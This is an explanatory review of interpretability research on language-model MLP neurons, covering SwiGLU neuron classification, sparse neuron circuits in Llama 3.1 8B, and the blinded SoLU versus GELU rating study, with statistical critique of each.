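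The sixth neuron's output vector promotes "again", while both its input vectors point away from "again". A positive gate value therefore means that the residual stream points away from the word. The four combinations look like this:

| Gate value | Linear value | Strongest activation | Effect on "again" | What the examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 3.48 | Promotes it | No obvious pattern |
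| Positive | Negative | −5.12 | Suppresses it | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Suppresses it | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | 1.58 | Promotes it | "Again" is the next word, or would be plausible |

When both values are negative, "again" is already a likely next word, as after "once", and the neuron makes it even more likely. The name "depletion neuron" suggests the opposite effect. Both values were negative in about 17% of the neuron's activations. The largest of these is less than half the size of the strongest activations with a positive gate, so a list of top examples would miss them.

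We also can't tell from the weights alone how often each combination occurs. The neuron's gate and linear vectors have a cosine of about 0.72, so if inputs pointed evenly in all directions, the two values would have the same sign about 75% of the time and most activations would be positive. But at least 67.7% were negative, because real inputs to the last layer are far from evenly distributed.

The same neuron is also a real example of the sign symmetry. Its strongest activations are +5.12 and −3.48 in the 2025 paper but −5.12 and +3.48 in GLUScope. Both pairs are correct because the linear and output vectors each have the opposite sign in GLUScope from the one they have in the paper.

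Gerstner and Schütze didn't intervene on the neuron, so we don't know how much these small activations change the model's predictions. The best causal evidence that negative gate values matter comes from Kong and colleagues, who damaged grammar in SwiGLU models by setting those values to zero in about 1% of neurons.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Gerstner and Schütze describe 0.5 as a relatively permissive cutoff. We can check how much it matters by reclassifying their six case studies with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6:

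| Neuron | Gate–output | Linear–output | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | 0.505 | 0.706 | Enrichment | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| "well" | 0.412 | 0.598 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment | Orthogonal output |
| "again" | 0.722 | −0.854 | Depletion | Depletion | Depletion |
| "these" | −0.499 | −0.578 | Depletion | Conditional depletion | Orthogonal output |
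| "when" | 0.581 | −0.418 | Depletion | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |
| "there" | −0.406 | 0.067 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output | Orthogonal output |

Either change moves four of the six neurons to another class, and only the "again" neuron keeps its class under both. The "these" neuron counts as conditional depletion only because its gate–output cosine falls short of the cutoff by less than 0.001.

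The neurons don't form six separate groups. In the middle layers, most belong to one broad cluster with moderately positive linear–output cosines, and the cutoff runs through it. Many orthogonal output neurons also lean towards enrichment. A different cutoff would therefore change the class percentages considerably, but the shift from positive to negative median cosines doesn't depend on a cutoff.

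You also can't tell from a neuron's class whether it is monosemantic. A neuron whose input vectors respond to three unrelated topics and whose output vector strengthens all three counts as an enrichment neuron, just like one that responds only to "review". All 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B have a class, but that doesn't mean anyone has interpreted them.

Weights can also help find the concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector into several directions, each strongly linked to a small set of tokens. They had a language model describe each direction and write texts to match the description. For 71% of descriptions in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the matching texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with 25% for random directions. This is good evidence that weights contain information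 about what activates a neuron, although the descriptions also drew on real text examples.

### What happens while the gate is closed

An enrichment neuron strengthens what it detects only while its gate is open (has a positive value). *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports that in ten gated models, 62% to 83% of gates were closed on a given token in roughly the first half of the network, excluding the earliest layers. In those layers, 53% to 91% of neurons had output vectors that pointed at least slightly along their linear vectors, so they weaken what they detect while their gates are closed.

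Each negative gate value has only a small effect, but together these effects can outweigh the larger ones from positive gate values. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has a gate value of −1 on 75% of tokens and 1 on the other 25%. SiLU gives −0.27 and 0.73, so the average is about −0.02. If the neuron's linear value is unrelated to its gate value, it slightly weakens the direction on average, even though its weights make it an enrichment neuron by definition.

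Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that a gated feed-forward layer counteracts, on average, 15% to 46% of a direction that an earlier layer added to the residual stream. The effect varies widely, and the layer amplifies a fifth to a third of directions instead. Closed neurons with aligned linear and output vectors accounted for most or all of the damping of the previous layer's contribution.

They also tested the role of negative gate values by training Qwen2.5 0.5B on a further 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of SiLU. In the original model, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine of −0.184 between their contributions. The cosine rose to +0.021 without the negative part, but was −0.170 in a control model given the same additional training with SiLU unchanged. The modified model's loss was also 0.165 higher than the control's. Compared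 with a single case study, this is much stronger evidence that closed gates affect the model's computation, but it concerns whole layers and doesn't show what any particular neuron means.

### Comparisons with ungated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure from older models. In GPT-2, neurons whose output vectors oppose their input vectors are mostly in early layers, and OPT's early token detectors tend to suppress the tokens that activate them. In gated models, the early-middle layers mostly contain neurons whose output vectors point along their linear vectors. GPT-2 and OPT also differ from the gated models in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show that the gate causes the difference in structure.

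A similar pattern appears in newer GELU models. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained models with up to 405 million parameters on recent web text. In the largest, 83% of neurons had an output vector that opposed the direction the neuron responded to. The relationship between input and output vectors was stronger than in any of 999 random re-pairings of vectors from the same layers, so training must have created it.

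But neurons with opposite cosines can serve the same function, so the cosines alone can be misleading. When active, a GELU neuron with an opposing output vector weakens what it detects. A SwiGLU neuron with an aligned output vector does the same when its gate is closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that Pythia-160M, which uses GELU, counteracted the previous layer's contribution about as much as some gated models did, but with neurons of the opposite alignment. OPT-1.3B showed no such effect.

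Neither the input-output classes nor GLUScope measures whether gated neurons are easier or harder to interpret than ungated ones. Gerstner and Schütze didn't use blinded raters or explanation scores, and they didn't apply the same procedure to an ungated model. For a fair test, researchers would first have to decide whether to count a gated neuron as one unit, two, or four. If raters saw 16 examples for each sign combination of a SwiGLU neuron but only 16 in total for a ReLU neuron, any difference in their judgements might come from the number of examples rather than the activation function.

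## Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

A model's answer usually depends on many neurons in many layers, so describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how the model arrives at it. A circuit is the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour, which can be as simple as choosing "are" instead of "is" after a plural subject.

For several years, most researchers thought that neurons were too polysemantic to use for tracing circuits. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, even a simple behaviour might involve thousands of them, and most of those would also do unrelated things. Researchers therefore traced circuits through larger components, such as attention heads, or through the features of sparse autoencoders.

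Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU neurons, they found neuron circuits about as small as circuits made of SAE features. The neuron circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the SAE circuits did.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit consists of nodes and the connections between them. Arora and colleagues define a node as one unit at one token position, so a neuron that matters at three positions counts as three nodes. To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every node outside it with that node's average over a dataset. This method, mean ablation, removes what is specific to the current sentence but keeps the node's typical contribution.

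They then measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form, averaged over the test sentences. M stands for the whole model, C for the model with only the circuit intact, C̄ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated.

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means that less of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

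Suppose m is 4.0 for the whole model and 0.5 with every node ablated. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or about 0.94. If m is 0.7 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.2/3.5, or about 0.06. Now suppose other neurons can perform the same function, so m is still 3.0 with the circuit ablated. Faithfulness stays at 0.94, but completeness rises to 0.71, because the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary.

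To score perfectly, a neuron circuit only has to restore what the neurons contributed, because only neurons count as nodes and the attention layers keep running. Both measures also compare only the two verb forms, so a circuit could score perfectly even if the model, with most neurons ablated, preferred some third word to either.

### The agreement task

The task comes from a benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used for SAE circuits. It has four sentence templates:

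| Template | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subject | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each example is paired with one in which the verb's subject has the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent", which takes "is". For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it.

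Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so intervening on them one at a time would be very expensive. Instead, the researchers estimated each node's effect with an attribution score and built a circuit from the k nodes with the highest scores. They began with a standard method called integrated gradients:

attribution = [a(x) − a(x′)] × average slope of m

Here a(x) and a(x′) are the node's activations on a sentence and its partner sentence, and the average is over values between the two. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and m rises by an average of 0.1 per unit of activation, the attribution is 0.15.

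### Activations and outputs

With this method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a feed-forward layer, and its output is the vector it adds to the residual stream after the output matrix combines all the neurons.

Earlier studies used the coordinates of this vector as the baseline for judging SAE features. Those coordinates are not neurons and, like those of the residual stream, don't form a privileged basis. Some of the evidence that seemed to favor SAE features over neurons therefore came from comparisons that didn't use neurons.

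Arora and colleagues think neurons do better because they form a privileged basis. Neurons' attribution scores vary more widely than those of the alternatives, so a few high-scoring neurons can account for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring neurons are also spread fairly evenly over the layers, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two. These findings are consistent with their explanation but don't establish it. A more direct test would be to replace the neurons with random mixtures, as Gurnee and colleagues did in GPT-2, and see whether the circuits grow.

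Neuron circuits built from outputs were larger than SAE feature circuits. Switching to activations removed most of the gap, and a better attribution method removed the rest.

### How RelP assigns credit

The method is relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025). Arora and colleagues developed it concurrently and adopted the same name. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current sentence, and uses the gradients of this simplified model to calculate attributions.

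SiLU multiplies the gate value g by σ(g). RelP treats σ(g) as a constant, fixed at its value for the current token, which turns the curve into a straight line through zero. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum at g = −1.28, where its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives no credit to anything that acts through the gate value, even though SiLU outputs −0.28 there. RelP instead uses σ(−1.28), or about 0.22, as the slope, and multiplying this by −1.28 gives the actual output of −0.28.

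Multiplying the gate term by the linear value needs another rule. For a gate value of 3 and a linear value of 2, the activation is about 5.7. With σ(3) fixed, multiplying each value by its slope credits each with 5.7, for a total of 11.4. RelP halves both amounts so that they add up to the actual activation. Without this "half rule", a path's credit would double at each gated layer, and a path through ten of them would count 1,024 times over.

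The equal split makes the attributions add up correctly, but it doesn't show which of the two values matters more. If only the gate value differs between a singular and a plural sentence, the earlier neurons responsible for the difference get roughly half the attribution they should.

RelP also holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant, so it can overlook neurons that act by changing them. It would give scores near zero to GPT-2's entropy neurons, which work through the final normalisation, and to any neuron whose only role is to switch attention heads off. Holding these values constant can't have inflated the agreement results, because Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model with nothing held constant, but it could matter for other behaviours.

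There is good evidence that RelP improves on ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the measured effects of interventions on 100 sentence pairs, in which the model had to identify the recipient of an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient method and 0.956 for RelP. But this experiment scored whole layers, so it doesn't show how accurate RelP is for individual neurons.

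### About 200 neurons

With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reach near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. RelP also took less compute than integrated gradients, needing one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the same neuron can appear at several positions. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". Even 200 distinct neurons would be about 0.04% of the model's neurons.

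Kong and colleagues' clamping experiment also linked agreement in Llama 3.1 8B to a small minority of neurons. Future work could usefully check whether the 200 neurons are among them.

Neuron circuits also remained small when the researchers chose nodes by measuring each activation from zero instead of using partner sentences. But a circuit with few nodes can still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

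The researchers repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have GELU gates. In the 2B model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and the 9B model showed the same pattern. Neurons came close to SAE features in both models, and an SAE with 65,000 features had no clear advantage over one with 16,000. The result therefore doesn't depend on SiLU, though all three models have gated neurons.

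### How different are learned features from neurons?

Transcoders are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using a larger set of rarely active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many of these features closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, such features made up between 6% and 37% of all features but between 58% and 83% of feature activations.

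Neuron-like features are also more reproducible than other transcoder features. In transcoders with 32,000 features trained from different random starting weights, about 94% of the neuron-like features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the rest. This makes it harder to argue that neurons are an arbitrary choice of unit.

Learned features are clearly better than neurons at detecting very specific patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished it. The feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in close to 0%. This fits what Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia's early layers. The figure for neurons was 20.1% in a newer Gemma model with many more of them, so the number of neurons seems to matter.

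Neurons do not always perform as well as learned features in circuits. At practical circuit sizes, neuron circuits accounted for less of the model's prediction than circuits built from one family of transcoders, but no less than circuits built from another.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a behaviour that involves intermediate steps. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already found evidence of these steps in a different model, using transcoders whose features can contribute to several layers.

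For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

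Varying the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. The labels cover only 9% of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons because their descriptions made sense. They had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit and at many positions. This is reasonable when looking for task-specific neurons, but it means the selected neurons don't fully account for the answer. Steering random neurons from the same circuit with the same strength would help show how much the labels explain.

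### Does a small circuit have interpretable neurons?

A neuron can have a clear role in one circuit and still be polysemantic. Each agreement sentence follows one of four templates, so a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chemistry would seem to detect only plurals. Its response to chemistry would appear only in other text.

A neuron can belong to many circuits even if each circuit is small. Suppose a model with 459,000 neurons has 100,000 different behaviours, each with a circuit of 200 neurons. The average neuron would then belong to about 44 circuits. Some of those behaviours might be closely related, but we can't tell how many from the size of the circuits.

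Some neurons in the agreement circuit do seem to have mixed meanings. Arora and colleagues inspected several of the most important ones for the template with a prepositional phrase:

| Neuron | Positive activations | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | English "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural nouns and verbs in other languages |
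| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, less consistently | Plural subjects in English |

It makes sense that these neurons affect agreement, because they all relate to grammatical number or person. Treating the two signs of a gated neuron as separate units would remove some of the mixture. But the descriptions still cover much more than whether an English subject is singular or plural.

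Another example from the same study shows that a neuron's meanings can be hard to count. When the model added two numbers, a neuron in layer 28 contributed to the answer if the sum ended in 7 and hardly at all otherwise. Its automatically generated description mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents and history. You could count this as one concept, a number ending in 7, or as two unrelated uses of the neuron.

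*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar problem in gated models more generally. Neurons were about as monosemantic as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less monosemantic when judged by examples from their whole activation range.

### What the activation function contributes

These experiments don't show whether SwiGLU makes circuits smaller or easier to read, because Arora and colleagues didn't trace neuron circuits in a ReLU or plain GELU model. They suggest that gates may have let models store more features without losing sparsity, but didn't test this. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the agreement task on Pythia-70M, a plain GELU model, but built their circuits from SAE features.

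A comparison would also have to account for the attribution method. ReLU multiplies a pre-activation by either 1 or 0, and this multiplier equals its slope, so holding the multiplier constant, as RelP does, doesn't change the gradient. RelP might therefore improve attributions more in models with smooth activation functions than in ReLU models. Testing circuits chosen by several methods would help separate the effect of the activation function from that of the method.

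Two other approaches try to make circuits readable by design without looking for a better activation function. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI kept GELU but forced most of the model's weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections. They also limited how many activations could be non-zero. On simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss, and one that matched opening and closing quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and some of their neurons are still polysemantic. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) instead removed the neurons' activation function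 and added a network that selects a few neurons from a very large pool for each token. Putting ReLU, GELU or Swish back worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Schug examined interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, where similar sets of neurons often processed related words, such as names or animals. The individual neurons might still be polysemantic, because this analysis covered only sets of neurons.

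## SoLU against GELU: a blinded human comparison

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of language models with the same size and settings but different activation functions. One model in each pair used GELU, and the other used SoLU, which the team had designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Raters then judged neurons from both models without knowing which model each neuron came from.

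### How SoLU works

GELU is approximately z × σ(1.7z), where z is the pre-activation. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, replaces the sigmoid σ with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For neuron i,

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ × exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. Unlike ReLU or GELU, SoLU is not a fixed curve that applies to each neuron separately, because a neuron's activation also depends on how active the others are. Elhage and colleagues give these examples for a layer of four neurons:

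| Pre-activations | Approximate activations |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

In the first row, the two large values suppress the small ones and halve each other. A concept that activates a single neuron, as in the second row, keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over four neurons, as in the third, loses three quarters of it. The researchers hoped that this difference would encourage the model to represent each concept with one neuron.

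### Why the models needed an extra normalisation

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. One would expect this if superposition helps ordinary models and SoLU prevents some of it.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation between SoLU and the output matrix. This operation subtracts the layer's average activation from each activation and divides the results by their standard deviation. With this change, each SoLU model performed like a GELU model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Results on other tests were mostly similar, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

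The normalisation also undoes part of what SoLU does. Take a layer of eight neurons and two inputs, one that activates a single neuron and one that activates four. Leaving out the learned scale and offset that usually follow, the numbers are:

| | One active neuron | Four active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | One 4, seven 0s | Four 2s, four 0s |
| After SoLU | One 3.5, seven 0s | Four 0.44s, four 0s |
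| After normalisation | One 2.6, seven −0.4s | Four 1s, four −1s |

Both vectors start with a length of 4. SoLU makes the second about a quarter as long as the first, but normalisation makes their lengths equal again. The concept spread over four neurons therefore influences the residual stream about as much as the one with its own neuron.

In fact, the softmax denominator has no effect on what these models compute. It divides all the activations in a layer by the same number, and the normalisation cancels any such common factor:

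LN(SoLU(z)) = LN(z × exp(z))

A model that used z × exp(z) before the normalisation would make the same predictions, but its activations would look different. The raters saw the activations from before the normalisation, but the values after it scale the neurons' output vectors.

### The rating experiment

The researchers compared models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They sampled 60 neurons from each GELU model and 60 from each SoLU model, or 600 in total. The SoLU models also had extra normalisation, so the researchers sampled another 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the normalisation but not SoLU.

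Three of the authors rated the neurons in random order. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, that contained the neuron's strongest activations. Darker red marked stronger activations. After one to two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

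In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of GELU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. In the 16-layer model with only the extra normalisation, the share was about halfway between those for GELU and SoLU.

SoLU seemed to help most in early layers. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding these layers in their ordinary models, but in SoLU models they easily found neurons for compound words and for words in particular languages. For example, one neuron responded to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. Gurnee and colleagues later found that GPT-2, a GELU model, also has many early neurons that respond to a single word.

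### How large is the sampling error?

If a share p₁ of the neurons in one model would pass and a share p₂ in the other, the standard error of the difference between two samples of n neurons is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For rates of 35% and 60% with n = 60, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0038 + 0.0040), or about 8.8 percentage points. The 25-point gap is nearly three standard errors, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. A similar gap appeared at all four smaller sizes. Combining those four sizes gives 240 neurons per group and a gap of more than five standard errors.

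The result for the 64-layer models is much weaker. The reported shares correspond to about 20 and 25 neurons out of 60. The 9-point gap is only about one standard error, which is again about 8.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +26 points, so SoLU might have had no benefit at this size, or about the same benefit as in the smaller models.

Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp decline in SoLU's benefit at around 50 billion parameters. But the drop from a 25-point gap to a 9-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. One explanation they offer is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise. If so, the share of GELU neurons that pass should also fall, but it hardly changed.

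The control with only the normalisation is also inconclusive. A result halfway between 35% and 60% is about 1.4 standard errors from each, so normalisation alone might have no effect or might account for the whole improvement. Some effect is plausible, because one very large activation raises the standard deviation and so shrinks all the others, which is also a kind of competition between neurons.

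These calculations cover only the error from sampling neurons, but the raters also differed. One passed about 20% of GELU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the other two passed about 40% and 60%. When the researchers discussed this afterwards, it seemed that the first rater had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations before raters see them, so a rater who counts them against a neuron will tend to favour SoLU.

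This might also have weakened the blinding. A SoLU neuron's passages should have fewer faintly highlighted words, and the raters knew how SoLU worked, so they may sometimes have been able to guess which model a neuron came from.

### Features hidden in small activations

Elhage and colleagues added the normalisation because they thought it would help with training. They later came to believe that it improved performance at least partly by letting superposition return through small activations.

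In their account, a SoLU model has two groups of features. Some line up with individual neurons and dominate the layer's activations whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons, and SoLU reduces them to small values. When no feature from the first group is active, the normalisation enlarges these small values enough for the rest of the model to use them.

To check this, the researchers collected text examples at many levels of activation, before and after the normalisation. The two sets can differ because the normalisation divides by a different number at each token. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the apparent meaning after normalisation, especially at low activations. One researcher then sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. Unrelated examples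 were again much more common among the weak activations after normalisation. The researchers warn that this check was informal and not blinded, but they found the effect too striking to dismiss.

If Elhage and colleagues are right, SoLU makes some features easier to interpret and others harder. The hidden features still matter to the model's performance and may be harder to study than in a GELU model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss them and wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer. The team still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before.

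Follow-up work has not settled whether the hidden features exist. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons that had small activations before the normalisation but a large effect on the loss, and found none that stood out. They did the work quickly at a hackathon, warn that nobody had carefully checked it, and consider the question unresolved. Their search might also miss a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, since each neuron would have only a small effect.

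Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared small SoLU and GELU models by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a trained linear map. Joining early SoLU layers to later GELU layers raised the loss more than the reverse. They suggest that SoLU reduces how much useful information the layers can carry. If so, the two kinds of model may represent different things even when they perform equally well on ordinary text. The models had only three or four layers, and the researchers didn't judge individual neurons.

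### What top examples leave out

The second reservation is about the rating method. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about it. Top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates *strongly*. They had hoped that neurons that were monosemantic at strong activations would usually be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to make large activations monosemantic. They now think the method is probably not a good guide for choosing between architectures, although it can still show which feature a neuron represents most strongly.

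SoLU is especially likely to benefit from this weakness. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 4 on musical terms and 2 on legal terms. With GELU, its activations are about 4.0 and 1.95, so in a passage containing both, a rater would see the legal terms highlighted about half as strongly as the musical ones. With SoLU in a large layer, the activation on musical terms is about 15 times as large as on legal terms, assuming the other neurons are similarly active in both cases, so the highlighting on the legal terms would be almost invisible. The rater might reject the GELU neuron and accept the SoLU neuron, even though both respond to the same two topics.

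Top examples can also mislead raters. Elhage and colleagues didn't deliberately include passages that fit a proposed rule but failed to activate the neuron, so a neuron that responds to "apple" only in recipes might pass as one that detects the word everywhere. A neuron with a simple but unfamiliar meaning might be rated uninterpretable because the rater didn't recognise that meaning within two minutes.

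A later Anthropic study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), tried to correct the bias towards strong activations. It divided each neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. A blinded rater scored how well each interval fitted a single explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether it matched the tokens the neuron promoted. The model had one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer had a median of 12, and the researchers considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

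The models and scoring rules were different, so this doesn't mean that ReLU neurons are harder to interpret than the GELU neurons in the earlier study, about a third of which passed. But Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic from their top examples alone. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found the same weakness in gated neurons.

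Better human ratings need not be very expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used people's labels of images to estimate the correlation between an explanation and a neuron's activations on *all* inputs. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. They cut this to roughly $4 by choosing the most informative images and statistically combining several raters' answers. They tested this only on image models, and long passages of text would probably take longer to judge.

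### Could the same method compare ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU?

Top examples would be poorly suited to comparing ReLU with GELU, because a neuron's strongest activations come from large positive pre-activations, where the two functions are almost identical. Replacing GELU with ReLU in one layer of a trained model would leave the top examples for that layer's neurons almost unchanged. Raters could therefore detect a difference only if the activation function had changed what the neurons learned to respond to strongly. Raters would also miss any use of negative values, which Kong and colleagues found to matter for grammar.

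Researchers would have to change the 80% rule before applying it to SwiGLU. A neuron with a different clear meaning for each sign would fail if the rater saw equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because neither meaning would explain more than half of them. Rating each sign separately would avoid this, but it would give a SwiGLU neuron two chances to pass.

Any such comparison would also need more neurons. If 35% of neurons passed in one model and 45% in the other, researchers who tested 60 neurons per model would probably miss the difference. They would need about 370 per model for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At 90 seconds per neuron, rating them all would take one person about 19 hours, which is feasible.

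SoLU and the extra normalisation make neurons in a layer compete with one another, while ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU compute each neuron's activation separately. So even if SoLU does make neurons more interpretable, that is no reason to think a sharper bend at zero would do the same, and we can't use the SoLU result to predict which of the other three functions will do best.

### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human comparison. SoLU models remain uncommon, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which automatically maps the token sequences that activate a neuron, used a six-layer SoLU model because earlier work had found SoLU neurons easier to interpret. It did not retest that finding. OpenAI's later test of other activation functions used automated explanation scores instead of human raters.

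Anthropic's researchers meanwhile gave up on making neurons monosemantic through sparsity. Bricken and colleagues even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each predict a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off:

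- If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron detects both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training would favour it. Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't produce fully monosemantic language models. But the example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four, the model could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero. The example also doesn't rule out that one activation function gives *more* monosemantic neurons than another.

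A recent study of small models suggests that strong competition between neurons can help interpretability if the layers are wide enough. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories, using the same random seed and data order. Their main model had 8,192 ReLU neurons per layer and set all but the eight largest activations at each token to zero. For 100 neurons from each model, a language model wrote a description of each neuron from the examples that activated it most, then used the description to decide which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

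| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Ordinary ReLU, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Ordinary ReLU, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |

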